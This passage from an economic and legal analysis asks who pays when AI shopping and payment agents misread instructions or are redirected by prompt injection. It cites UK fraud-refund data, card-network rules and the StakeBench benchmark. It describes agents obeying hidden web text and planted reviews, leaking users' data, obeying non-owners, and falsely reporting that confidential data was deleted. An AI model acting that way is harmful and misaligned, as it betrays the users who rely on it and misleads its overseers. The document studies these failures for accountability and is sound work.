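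Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses from international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that entire increase, the net fall in fraud was only £34 million, about as much as the firms spent on prevention. Frontier Economics also counts administrative costs and an estimated £18 million fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported. It puts the net result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, but expects the true figure to be positive because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

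Britain also tried a policy that did not change who paid for fraud. From October 2023, the regulator published how much fraud the largest banking groups suffered and how much they refunded. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with one another, but Frontier Economics found little sign that publication changed their spending on prevention, and no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers. If the same holds for AI agents, publishing attack rates may do much less to improve security than making someone pay for successful attacks.

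### Why reported losses are still rising

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that refunding victims "is not stopping fraud". Its figures show that losses from APP scams rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million (Seers, 2026, *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*).

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sources date scams. UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the money leaves the account. Victims may take an average of 18 months to report an investment scam, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 were for scams that happened before the rule. UK Finance also includes international payments and losses by larger companies. When Frontier Economics sorted its data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sets of figures broadly agreed.

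The newest figures are harder to explain this way. In the first half of 2026, APP losses rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, and the number of cases rose 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive. Most victims notice that within weeks, so slow reporting probably doesn't account for most of the extra cases.

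Growth in scams that the rule doesn't cover may account for more of the increase. The consumer group Which? (2026) pointed to sharp increases in international transfers and in transfers within the same bank, neither of which the rule covers. The Payment Systems Regulator's (2026) count of claims that qualify for a refund has been fairly steady. Firms closed about 58,400 of these claims in the first quarter of 2026, 5% more than in the previous quarter but 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. So the rule may still be holding down the scams it covers while the total rises.

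The rule also leaves out the companies through which criminals find their victims. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases started on online platforms and another 16% on phone networks. A social media company that removed a fake shop's advertisement might prevent hundreds of scams, but all the savings on refunds would go to banks. UK Finance wants such companies to face stronger duties and perhaps to contribute money. It represents the firms that now pay, but the same argument explains why banks did so little about incoming fraud before 2024.

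### Do refunds make customers careless?

Critics of the British rule predicted that people who expected a refund would stop checking where they sent their money, or would invent scams to claim one. The worry is reasonable, because banks take less care when they are shielded from losses, and their customers could do the same.

*Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator's statement on the study, reports no evidence of reckless behaviour. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been careless, and 0.5% because the customer had made the scam up. Earlier, scam losses were almost four times lower on payments covered by the voluntary code, whose members refunded much more, than on other payments. This shows that generous refunds and low losses can coexist, but not that refunds reduce fraud, because large banks with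 good defences were more likely to sign the code.

These rejection rates are weaker evidence than they look. Banks told Frontier Economics that the carelessness exception was hard to use even when they believed a customer had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims under the exception, while others never used it, which suggests the rate depends as much on the bank's practices as on customers' behavior. A few firms also suspected invented claims had increased but couldn't prove it.

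The stronger reason to doubt the objection is that most people didn't know about the rule. Only 24% of consumers did in a January 2025 survey, and a refund people don't expect can't make them careless. For the same reason, the first year can't show how customers will behave once the rule is well known. Cases have risen since then, which could reflect growing carelessness or better scams. APP scams have also grown in Ireland, from 35% of payment fraud by value in 2024 to more than 45%, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. Generous refunds are an unlikely cause there, because the Irish central bank is still pressing firms to do more for victims who have lost money.

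Customers also have some reasons to be careful. The average purchase scam in the first half of 2026 cost about £690, so with a £100 deduction from the refund, a victim would still bear about a seventh of the loss. Victims would also have to make a claim and admit that someone had fooled them. In the regulator's survey, 85% of victims reported long-term effects, which a refund doesn't remove.

### What carries over to AI agents

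The British results support the idea that insulation from losses matters more than wealth. Many of the largest banks, which could most easily absorb fraud, had volunteered to refund their customers. The highest fraud rates were mostly at firms outside the code, and those firms improved most once they had to pay. A rich deployer that refunds its users may therefore protect them better than a small one that doesn't, although the large banks also had more experience and better equipment.

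Fraud is also likely to move to whatever a new rule doesn't cover. If deployers had to refund card purchases but not cryptocurrency payments, attackers would have a reason to steer agents towards cryptocurrency. The fake documentation page that Zscaler found already gives agents instructions for paying in cryptocurrency.

Control of the evidence could matter as much as it did with cash machines. The man who received air filters instead of a dehumidifier knows only what arrived, while the company behind the shopping app has the record of what its agent read. If the company says its agent is secure, he can't easily show otherwise. A rule that formally makes deployers liable would help him little unless the company also had to produce that record or pay.

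The argument about careless customers changes when an agent does the shopping. A person making a bank transfer can read a warning and stop, but someone who has delegated a purchase may never see the page that tricked his agent, so making him bear the loss can't make him read it more carefully. It could still make him set a lower spending limit or, if he could tell which agents were better, choose a better one.

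American shops could stop copied cards from working in their stores by installing chip terminals, but no product on sale would do the same for text planted to hijack an agent. A deployer that suddenly became liable for hijacked purchases might decide it was cheapest to ask for a thumbprint on every order, or to stop offering the agent to people whose purchases looked risky. Some British payment firms similarly told Frontier Economics that firms might stop serving higher-risk customers, though there was no clear evidence of serious harm to the market in the first year.

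The timing of losses may differ too. British banks learned of the final rule in December 2023 and had about ten months to prepare. They were dealing with tens of thousands of separate scams a month, so they could see which controls worked and adjust them. A deployer's worst losses may come in rare bursts. Liability would then give the deployer the same reason to prepare as the banks had, but it would have far less experience to draw on when deciding what to prepare for.

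## Who pays today when an agent's purchase goes wrong?

Since October 2024, British rules have specified who must refund a customer whom a criminal tricked into making a bank transfer. But by November 2026 no government had passed a law on who pays when an AI agent buys on its own, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which sells software for fighting chargebacks. Banks and shops therefore apply rules meant for human buyers. Who bears the loss depends on what went wrong, how the agent paid and, more than one would expect, how the customer words the complaint.

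### From complaint to final loss

The man who received air filters instead of a dehumidifier starts with his card issuer. If he says he never agreed to the purchase, it is a fraud claim. If he accepts that his agent made a purchase but says it bought the wrong thing, it is a consumer dispute, the category for goods that never arrive or don't match their description. The issuer relies on his claim, so the same order could fall into either category.

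The issuer credits his account and sends the dispute through the card network to the shop's bank, which takes the $400 back from the shop and charges it a fee. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence that the charge was proper, and it loses automatically if it misses the deadline. If the evidence persuades the issuer, the $400 goes back on the man's bill. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides.

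Whoever loses the dispute, the man or the shop, is out $400. The issuer pays if the network's rules made it liable for the fraud, and the shop's bank pays if the shop has gone bust. The company behind the shopping app has no part in this process because it neither sold the goods nor took the payment. Chargeflow found no card rule that makes such a company liable. Such a company pays only if it promised to, chooses to, or loses a lawsuit.

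A deployer takes on responsibility for payment disputes when it acts as the merchant of record, the business that formally takes the card payment. OpenAI's shopping protocol leaves that role, and full liability for disputes, with the shop. *Perplexity vs OpenAI ACP*, a comparison by the chargeback company Justt, describes Perplexity as the merchant of record for purchases made through its service, and warns that a shop may then learn little about disputes over its own goods.

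If a payment passes 3-D Secure's identity check, the issuer bears the loss from a fraud claim, but not from a consumer dispute. Agents often can't pass that check. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, the issuer looks at up to 150 pieces of data about the buyer's device and behaviour. An agent connects from a data centre and has no typing rhythm, so the issuer asks for more proof, such as a code sent by text message. The agent has no phone to receive the code, so the purchase fails.

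When an agent types a card number into a checkout page, the shop carries the fraud risk. The card networks' alternative is a token, a substitute card number that the network provides for a registered agent to use. Chargeflow says the card issuer typically carries the fraud risk on authenticated payments made with these tokens.

Shops also lose much of their usual evidence when an agent makes the purchase. To defeat a false complaint, a shop might show that the order came from the customer's own laptop after he had compared three models for twenty minutes. An agent's order comes from the deployer's server, and there may be no browsing to show. The shop instead needs a record of what the customer told the agent to do, and the deployer holds that record.

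### Whether the agent had authority

The main American rule for credit cards is Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but use is unauthorised only if the buyer had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave, such as "replace my dehumidifier for up to $400". Implied authority covers whatever the job reasonably requires, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the buyer has permission, even if the buyer doesn't.

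Under the doctrine of apparent authority, someone who hands over a payment card can be liable for purchases they did not allow. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had given a pilot a card to buy fuel for non-charter flights. He also used it to buy fuel for charter flights, and a federal appeals court held the company liable because giving him the card had made him appear authorized to use it. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 briefing by the law firm Goodwin, says the same broad standard arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

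Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that he did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The issuer must investigate and, if the complaint is valid, credit him. He doesn't have to show that the purchase was unauthorized, so this is often the better option for someone whose agent bought the wrong thing. Goodwin notes that in practice the merchant bears the loss, not the bank.

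Debit cards and transfers from bank accounts come under Regulation E, which is less generous. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. FBT Gibbons imagines a consumer who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. She chose to give the agent access, so she probably has no claim. Regulation E has no equivalent of the rule about goods not delivered as agreed, either. (A debit-card holder can still try the card network's own dispute process. Someone who paid by bank transfer can't.)

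Both law firms expect the customer to lose a Regulation E claim over an agent's mistake. Goodwin calls the law between customers and their banks largely settled, since anyone who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows. FBT Gibbons calls it a gap that no regulator has addressed. It thinks customers lose by accident, because the rule's drafters assumed that a consumer either authorised a payment or didn't.

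Companies have less protection than consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law, governs wire transfers and commercial payment orders. A company and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and if the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody there authorised it. So if a purchasing agent pays a forged invoice by wire, the company that deployed the agent loses the money.

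### Visa's rules for agents

Visa began regulating agent purchases directly with a framework dated 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow reports that the requirements are in section 4.1.23 of the 24 October edition. A company that offers a paying agent must register with Visa. It must check the cardholder's identity and get consent before the agent stores a card or acts on instructions, and the instructions must have an expiry date. The agent may buy only within the cardholder's criteria and must pay with the token. An order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days.

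Rule 4.1.23.10 matters most for the $400. According to Chargeflow and TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, it makes the cardholder responsible for any action of a registered agent provider, as if the cardholder had made the payment.

The rule probably doesn't oblige the man to keep the filters and pay for them, although it would if it were read alone. Visa says that its rules govern the participation of its financial-institution clients, and it sends cardholders with a question about a charge to their issuer. The man isn't one of those clients, and a private rulebook can't remove his rights under a federal statute. Chargeflow reports that the section also contains no dispute procedure of its own, so an issuer has to decide how much weight to give the rule when the man complains. The rule weakens his position if he claims that he never authorised the purchase, but it does much less to answer a complaint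 that the goods weren't delivered as agreed.

The section also leaves a conflict unresolved. If an agent buys air filters for a man who asked for a dehumidifier, it has gone outside his criteria, so its provider has broken a Visa rule. Visa can disqualify the provider from the programme, which would hurt a company whose business is shopping, but the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase. Goodwin adds that a provider that follows all of Visa's rules can avoid Visa's fines but still face a breach-of-contract claim from its customer.

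Visa expects few changes to how disputes work. Its product chief, Jack Forestell, said in June that Visa would ask, as it does for any transaction, whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. The exception he saw, according to The American Bazaar, was a case where both had acted properly but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". He said Visa was changing its tokens and data collection to prevent such cases. A prompt injection is one such case, and he didn't say who would pay for it.

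Mastercard has even less in writing. FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public Transaction Processing Rules don't mention agents. The company instead relies on products, chiefly Agent Pay, which registers agents, gives them tokens and records what the buyer meant to buy. Chargeflow found nothing about disputes on the Agent Pay pages. A bank therefore has to reason from older rules, which divide purchases into those a cardholder starts and those a merchant starts with a card it already has on file. If an agent waits two weeks for a price to fall and then buys from a shop its user has never heard of, the purchase doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the cardholder wasn't there and the merchant had no card on file.

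The rules may leave these points open partly because of who writes them. Wagman observes that AI companies, payment firms and shopping platforms all gain from shared technical standards, but that each would rather someone else bore the losses.

### A thief uses a stolen card

Suppose a thief gives a stolen credit-card number to a shopping agent and has it order a $400 dehumidifier. The cardholder didn't authorize the purchase, so she owes at most $50, the same as if the thief had placed the order himself, and many issuers waive even that.

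If the agent typed the card number into an ordinary checkout page, the shop loses the $400, as it would have if the thief had typed it himself. If the payment went through a network's agent programme with proper authentication, the issuer normally bears the loss. That seems reasonable, since the issuer has the real cardholder's phone number and can check with her before it lets anyone attach the card to an agent. That check matters more than the fingerprint scan at purchase, because the scan only proves that the phone's owner approved the order, and the phone may belong to the thief.

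The deployer could also help, for example by noticing that one new account has added six cards in different names. But the $400 isn't its money, so it gains little by looking.

### The agent misreads an instruction

Now suppose nobody attacked the agent. It read "replace my dehumidifier", took this to mean replacement filters, and bought $400 worth.

The man would probably lose a fraud claim, because he told the agent to buy something with his card and the shop saw a valid order. His consumer dispute is stronger. He would get his money back if the issuer compares the parcel with his instruction, but not if it compares the parcel with the agent's order, which the shop filled exactly. Chargeflow expects the shop to lose unless it can show that the order matched both the shop's listing and the man's instruction. No regulator has said whether goods count as "delivered as agreed" when they match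 the agent's order but not the buyer's instruction.

A shop with a decent returns policy would take the filters back, and the man would lose only the postage and an afternoon. Most small errors will presumably end this way. The expensive errors involve purchases that can't be refunded, such as Wagman's flights.

The instruction may also not cover the point in dispute. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight which meets every condition the traveller set, but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that he never authorised an unusable ticket. Goodwin warns merchants to expect the same argument from travellers who have changed their minds.

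Goodwin sees the main open question as whether he could instead recover the money from the agent's provider. No statute covers this, so a court would apply common-law principles case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $400, so the provider benefits from the uncertainty, at least until the claims are large or numerous enough for someone to combine them.

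### A web page redirects the agent

In the original example, the agent understood the request perfectly well and then obeyed the affiliate marketer's hidden text.

The man now has a better argument that the purchase was unauthorised. He could argue that the agent stopped acting for him when it started following the marketer's instructions, and that the marketer never had any authority over his card. The official commentary on Regulation E offers some support by analogy, because it treats a transfer as unauthorised when someone obtained the card or code from the consumer by fraud or robbery. But the marketer never obtained the card. The man gave it to the agent voluntarily, and the shop could not see that anything was wrong. The court in the fuel-card case cared about how things looked to outsiders, and to them a redirected agent looks the same as any other.

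No court has ruled on either argument, and no regulator has applied either regulation to a hijacked agent. If issuers treat the purchase as authorised, the man is left with a consumer dispute, and he or the shop loses the $400, as happens after an honest mistake. If issuers treat it as fraud, the shop bears the loss on an ordinary card payment, but the issuer may bear it on an authenticated payment made with a token. Either way, the marketer keeps his commission unless someone finds him.

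The buyer may not know whether to argue that the agent misread him or that a web page misled it, because only the deployer's log shows which happened. TinyFish points out that Visa's 120-day confirmations preserve what was processed but not the reasoning behind it, and that neither big card network has a public dispute code for agents.

New payment protocols could prevent some of these losses. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign one record of the request and another of the cart's contents, which FBT Gibbons says counters attacks that alter the agent's instructions along the way. Software can reject a cart full of filters if the signed request is for "one dehumidifier, at most $400", but not if it is for "household goods, at most $400". Wagman objects that a signature proves what the user authorised, not that the agent interpreted it properly. According to Chargeflow, none of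 the protocols decides who pays.

### A payment that nobody can reverse

Everything so far assumes that the agent pays by card, but it can also pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets a website request payment and an agent send it in a few moments, without a person's involvement. The payment settles at once, and neither the buyer nor a bank has a right to reverse it.

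If the redirected agent had bought the filters this way, the man would have lost $400 unless the shop chose to refund him. An honest shop might do so, but the attackers behind the fake software licence that Zscaler found, who asked for cryptocurrency, would not. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens or reverse a transfer, but FBT Gibbons says that most do so only when a court or the police request it, so this is useless for ordinary mistakes. Federal stablecoin legislation covers reserves and redemption but gives consumers no protections like those in Regulation E.

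The loss then stays with whoever funded the wallet, whether a consumer or a company, so it is easy to predict who will bear it. A shop might reasonably prefer stablecoins, and offer a discount for them, because it would never face a chargeback. A user who accepted the discount would give up protection against their own agent's failures, perhaps without noticing.

### American Express and OpenAI make different promises

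American Express has gone further than the other networks. It says in *The next generation of commerce* that it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. This is still a promise of future protection, with full terms to follow.

The protection would apply only to purchases made with US credit cards that American Express issues itself, by agents that have registered with the company and send it a record of the purchase the customer approved. Any purchase that deviates from that record counts as an error. The customer must first try to return the goods where possible. American Express would then cover the whole charge and other reasonable costs that resulted directly from the error. It may refuse claims where the request was subjective, using terms such as "best" or "really nice".

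The man who asked for a dehumidifier under $400 would have a good claim, but he probably wouldn't if he had asked for the best dehumidifier and received a poor one. The published terms define an error by its result, so a purchase caused by a malicious page might also qualify, though American Express doesn't mention attacks.

This is the only one of the four arrangements in which a payment company offers to pay for an agent's bad judgement. American Express can do this more easily than Visa because it often acts as both the network and the issuer, while Visa would need thousands of banks to agree. It also controls which agents may register, so it could keep out the ones that cost it money. But Chargeflow notes that American Express hasn't said how it will treat merchants. If it recovers its refunds from them through ordinary disputes, the promise protects cardholders without giving anyone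 a new reason to build a better agent.

OpenAI takes the opposite approach in ChatGPT Wallet. Under section 14 of its *Service terms* (2026), updated on the day of the launch, users are responsible for transactions that agents make on their behalf. Users must give appropriate guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly raise errors with their bank or payment provider. According to Chargeflow, under the Wallet's separate terms OpenAI is not the merchant and does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it, though it may share its records.

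OpenAI's users keep their cards' existing protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Companies other than OpenAI provide and pay for those protections.

The Wallet's approval step also affects who is likely to win a dispute, because it records what the user agreed to buy. The approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details shown on the screen, and the user must approve again if any of these change. If the shop then sends something else, the man has excellent evidence. But if the screen showed air filters and he tapped without looking, he gave actual authority for air filters, and the shop can prove it. The step therefore prevents many losses but shifts a good part of the rest from shops to careless users. American Express' first agent integration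 is with this same Wallet, so a user who pays with one of its cards may eventually be better off than one who pays with a Visa.

Contracts can also move losses onto a deployer. Goodwin expects large merchants to make agent platforms take the risk of authorisation disputes, and smaller merchants to lack the bargaining power to do the same. A platform may therefore bear more of the loss on an order from a national chain than on the same order from a corner shop.

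### The same purchase in Europe and Britain

EU and British law resemble American law on stolen cards. A customer generally bears no more than €50 of an unauthorised payment in the EU, or £35 in Britain, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Whether a payment was authorised depends on the payer's consent, so it is unclear, as in the United States, whether a hijacked agent's payment counts as authorised.

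Stronger checks at the point of payment may prevent some of these cases. Both systems require two independent proofs of identity for most online payments, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Visa says every transaction in its European agent programme used passkeys (login credentials stored on the user's device) and was linked to a verified user and an explicit instruction.

The larger difference is that European and British consumers can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, while American federal law provides no such general right. Under the European and British rules, the man with the filters could return them, perhaps paying the postage himself, and nobody would have to establish why his agent bought them. The shop would bear the cost of a used box and a lost sale. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates, so it wouldn't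 help Wagman's family.

In Britain, credit-card issuers also share liability for a seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation on goods priced above £100 and up to £30,000. That doesn't help here, because the shop that sold the filters broke no promise. Britain's refund rule for people tricked into payments doesn't help either, because it covers bank transfers, not cards. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed rules on agents that sign contracts for consumers, but Chargeflow reports that they would not determine who pays for a chargeback.

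### Why a shop can't simply absorb the disputes

A merchant that loses these disputes might treat them as a cost of business, but card networks limit how far it can do so.

Each month, Visa divides a merchant's total number of fraud reports and disputes by its number of settled online sales. According to Chargeflow, Visa's usual threshold from April 2026 in the United States, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific is a ratio of 1.5% and at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. Mastercard's programme starts at 100 chargebacks, if they also amount to at least 1.5% of the previous month's payments. A merchant that reaches either threshold may have to pay fees. Goodwin warns that its payment processor or bank may also drop it, and an online shop that can't take card payments usually goes out of business.

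The software company from the earlier example makes $80 on each honest $100 sale and loses $40 on each fraudulent one. If it handles 200,000 orders a month and 2% end in a dispute, it loses $160,000 on the 4,000 bad orders and makes about $15.7 million on the rest. Judging only by its own accounts, the company could and should tolerate this loss indefinitely.

But the 2% dispute ratio is above Visa's threshold, and 4,000 disputes is well over 1,500. Suppose a stricter filter would stop 1,100 of the disputed orders but also turn away 2,000 honest ones. It would save $44,000 and lose $160,000 in profit, so it isn't worth buying under the marginal rule. The company buys it anyway because it brings the ratio just below Visa's 1.5% threshold.

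The limit makes sense for the network, because every dispute takes up bank staff time and annoys a cardholder, and the merchant pays for only part of that. But the 1.5% limit doesn't depend on what the next safeguard costs, so it can push a merchant past the efficient amount of protection as well as towards it.

Small shops can have a higher dispute rate before Visa's rule applies to them. A shop with 10,000 orders a month would reach 1,500 records only at a dispute rate of 15%. Mastercard's threshold applies to much smaller merchants, at roughly 6,700 payments a month.

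Agent orders could use up this allowance quickly. No public source reports how often customers dispute them, so Chargeflow uses invented figures. If customers dispute 0.6% of a merchant's ordinary orders and 6% of its agent orders, the merchant stays at or below 1.5% as long as agents place no more than a sixth of its orders. At these rates the software company would still earn an average of $72.80 on each agent order, so it would have to turn away profitable business to stay within that limit.

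A dispute counts toward a shop's limit even if somebody else reimburses the shop, so a deployer could promise to cover every loss its agent causes and still leave the shop over the limit. The shop's best defence is to refund the customer before he goes to his bank, even when it expects to win the dispute. Shops therefore bear more of the cost of agents' mistakes than they would under the dispute rules alone.

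A shop can also refuse to deal with agents. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers already ban them, though not necessarily because of disputes. Bans would eventually hurt deployers, since people won't pay for a shopping agent that half the shops turn away. But shops that can't tell good agents from bad ones will block them all, so one careless deployer bears only a small part of the loss.

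The table summarizes the likely results under American rules. It excludes voluntary company refunds and counts a party as able to prevent a loss only if that party could have done so at a reasonable cost.

| What went wrong | Who pays the $400 | Who could have prevented it | Same party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card at an ordinary checkout | The shop | The issuer, the deployer and, to some extent, the shop | Partly |
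| A thief uses a stolen card through a network's agent programme | Usually the issuer | The issuer, when someone adds the card; the deployer | Mostly |
| The agent misreads an instruction (credit card) | The shop or the user; American Express if its promise takes effect and applies | The deployer and the model developer; the user, by giving clearer instructions or reading the approval screen | Only if the user pays and could have caught it |
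| A malicious page redirects the agent (credit card) | The shop or the user; possibly the issuer if it counts as fraud | The deployer, the model developer and the site that carried the hidden text; the user, if asked to approve | Rarely |
| A malicious page redirects the agent (stablecoin) | The user | The deployer, the model developer and the site that carried the hidden text | No |
| A company's own agent pays a forged invoice by wire | The company | The company, with its model developer | Mostly |

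## Which losses reach customers and third parties?

A chargeback shifts only the price of a purchase, and only after someone complains. Suppose a shopping app's agent buys $400 of air filters for a man who wanted to replace his broken dehumidifier. Even if the shop takes back the filters and refunds him, he has lost an afternoon, and the seller of the dehumidifier he wanted has lost a sale. The company behind the app bears neither loss, so neither gives it a direct financial reason to build a more robust agent.

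### Claims that fail and claims nobody makes

A deployer can avoid a loss by refusing to pay and waiting for the customer to give up. Air Canada refused to pay for its chatbot's mistake, but the customer took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and won the small-claims case (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after the trip, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630 for two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but offered only a C$200 coupon.

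Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

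In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a tribunal made the deployer, Air Canada, pay for its chatbot's wrong advice, but Moffatt had to pursue the C$651 for 15 months. The tribunal isn't a court, as Business Law Today points out, so its reasoning doesn't bind judges elsewhere. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and it only gave advice, but a refund agent that wrongly rejects a valid claim would harm a customer in much the same way.

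The effect on an airline's incentives depends on how many other customers would persist that long. Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 20 customers, costing each of them C$651, and one of them wins C$812. The airline then pays for only about 6% of the harm. About 16 of the 20 would have to win for the airline to pay for all the harm.

Many fraud victims never file a complaint. Americans reported losing more than $12 billion to fraud in 2024 to the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency. The agency estimates that the true total may have been as high as $195.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. *The Scam Economy* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, estimates that online scams and crimes cost $119 billion or more in 2024, about seven times what victims reported to the FBI.

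These gaps probably overstate how many losses escape the payment system, because people are much more likely to call their bank than a government agency. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023), an analysis of a US Justice Department survey, found that 67% of victims had contacted a bank or card company and only 7% had reported the theft to the police. Even so, a third hadn't contacted a bank or card company.

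### Time that nobody refunds

People who get all their money back still spend time on the problem. In the same survey, 56% of victims needed a day or less to resolve it, but 10% felt severe distress. Claims Journal's *Statistics Indicate 1 in 14 Fell Prey to Identity Theft in 2012* (2013) reports that victims in a 2012 survey spent an average of about three hours dealing with misuse of an existing credit card, and about 30 hours if a criminal had used their personal details to open an account or commit other fraud.

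Suppose the company behind the shopping app refunded the man's $400 at once, but he still spent three hours sorting it out. If his time is worth $20 an hour, he would lose $60, and the company would bear 87% of the $460 total harm. Such a small gap between the company's loss and the total harm makes little difference to how much protection the company should buy.

People may not complain about a small loss if complaining takes too long. An attacker who took $3 from each of 100,000 people would make $300,000, and the deployers might hear from very few of the victims.

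### Attacks that leave the customer satisfied

Some attacks produce no complaint because the customer doesn't know anything went wrong. Wang and colleagues built StakeBench, a set of tests that sorts attacks on shopping agents by who is harmed. Attacks on users include unwanted purchases, altered orders and leaked data. Attacks on sellers include biased reviews and malicious cancellations. Attacks on the platform, meaning the marketplace that hosts the sale, make an agent obey a fake official notice or skip a required step.

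The benchmark covers 12 kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues wrote 22 attack templates and applied each to 12 product categories, for a total of 264 cases. They ran every case three times on each of two agent programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with each of two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action, such as completing the purchase. The table gives the results for the 13 templates that planted text in the shop, averaged over the two models.

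| Party attacked | Attack succeeded: NanoBrowser | Attack succeeded: BrowserUse | User's task disrupted: NanoBrowser | User's task disrupted: BrowserUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 49.5% | 50.5% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| Seller | 60.0% | 56.7% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Platform | 48.2% | 46.1% | 34.6% | 35.4% |

The platform figures average the rates for four kinds of harm, so they don't give the share of runs in which a marketplace was harmed. Wang and colleagues also counted every planted-text attack on a user or seller as an attack on the platform.

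Both models date from 2025, and the best current ones follow planted instructions far less often, so these rates are too high for a new agent. GPT-5 judged the runs and agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time. The difference between the two halves of the table is more informative than the rates. Attacks on users succeeded in about 50% of runs but disrupted the user's task in only about 19%. Even if every disrupted run was also a successful attack, the attack succeeded and the user's task was still completed in at least 31% of runs, or about three in five of the successful attacks.

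In one template, the user lets the agent buy a different product if the reviews recommend one. An attacker then plants a review recommending their own product. With BrowserUse, the agent bought the attacker's product in 71% of runs when it belonged to the category the user wanted, and in 31% when it didn't. With NanoBrowser, the figures were 79% and 28%. So a marketer who swaps one dehumidifier for another is more likely to succeed than one who swaps a dehumidifier for air filters, and much less likely to get caught.

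The deployer will learn of such an attack only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to the agent and complains. The user has a working dehumidifier at a believable price, and the seller who lost the sale never knew an order was coming, so neither is likely to complain. The planted review is recorded in the deployer's log, but without a complaint the deployer has little reason to look there.

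Suppose planted reviews lead an agent to buy a substitute that costs the user $30 more than it's worth, and the honest seller would have earned $40 from the sale. The external loss is $70, and the deployer loses nothing. The $40 only moves from one seller to another, as in any theft, but honest sellers who keep losing sales this way will eventually spend money fighting planted reviews or start planting their own. The cheated seller has no contract with the deployer, and to sue its rival it would need evidence from a log it has never seen.

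### Leaked personal data

Another StakeBench attack tries to get the agent to post the user's personal details in a public product review. The agent can post them and still buy the right item, so the user may have no charge to dispute. GPT-5 never posted the details in either agent program, while Gemini 2.5 Flash posted them in 44% of runs with NanoBrowser and 28% with BrowserUse.

A shopping agent mostly holds its own user's data, but an agent that reads email also has access to what other people wrote to that user. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying out and attacking six agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual computers. Some of the agents obeyed people who weren't their owners and disclosed sensitive information. Agents also reported deleting confidential information that was still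 accessible, a mistake that would make a leak harder to contain. The researchers set out to find failures and gave the agents more freedom than a careful company would, so the study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

Someone whose details leak this way may never have heard of the deployer. To recover anything, the victim would have to show where the thief got the data, and Harrell and Thompson found that only 21% of identity-theft victims knew. The other 79% could not use a legal right to compensation from whoever leaked the data. A leak could therefore take up 30 hours of a victim's time without any loss to the deployer.

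### Companies that use someone else's agent

Suppose a small building firm subscribes to an agent that pays its invoices, and the agent wires 60,000 dollars to a fraudster who sent a forged invoice. Wire-transfer rules generally leave the loss with the company whose account the money came from, and consumer protections don't apply.

The building firm has a contract with the deployer, so it can try to recover the money under that contract. If the contract limits the deployer's liability to a year's fees of 2,400 dollars, the deployer bears 4% of the loss and the firm bears the rest. In this case the deployer avoids most of the loss because of its contract terms, not because the victim stays silent, so better fraud detection wouldn't change who pays.

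The genuine supplier never dealt with the deployer. The building firm normally still owes it the money, so the supplier should be paid, though late, unless losing the 60,000 dollars puts the firm out of business.

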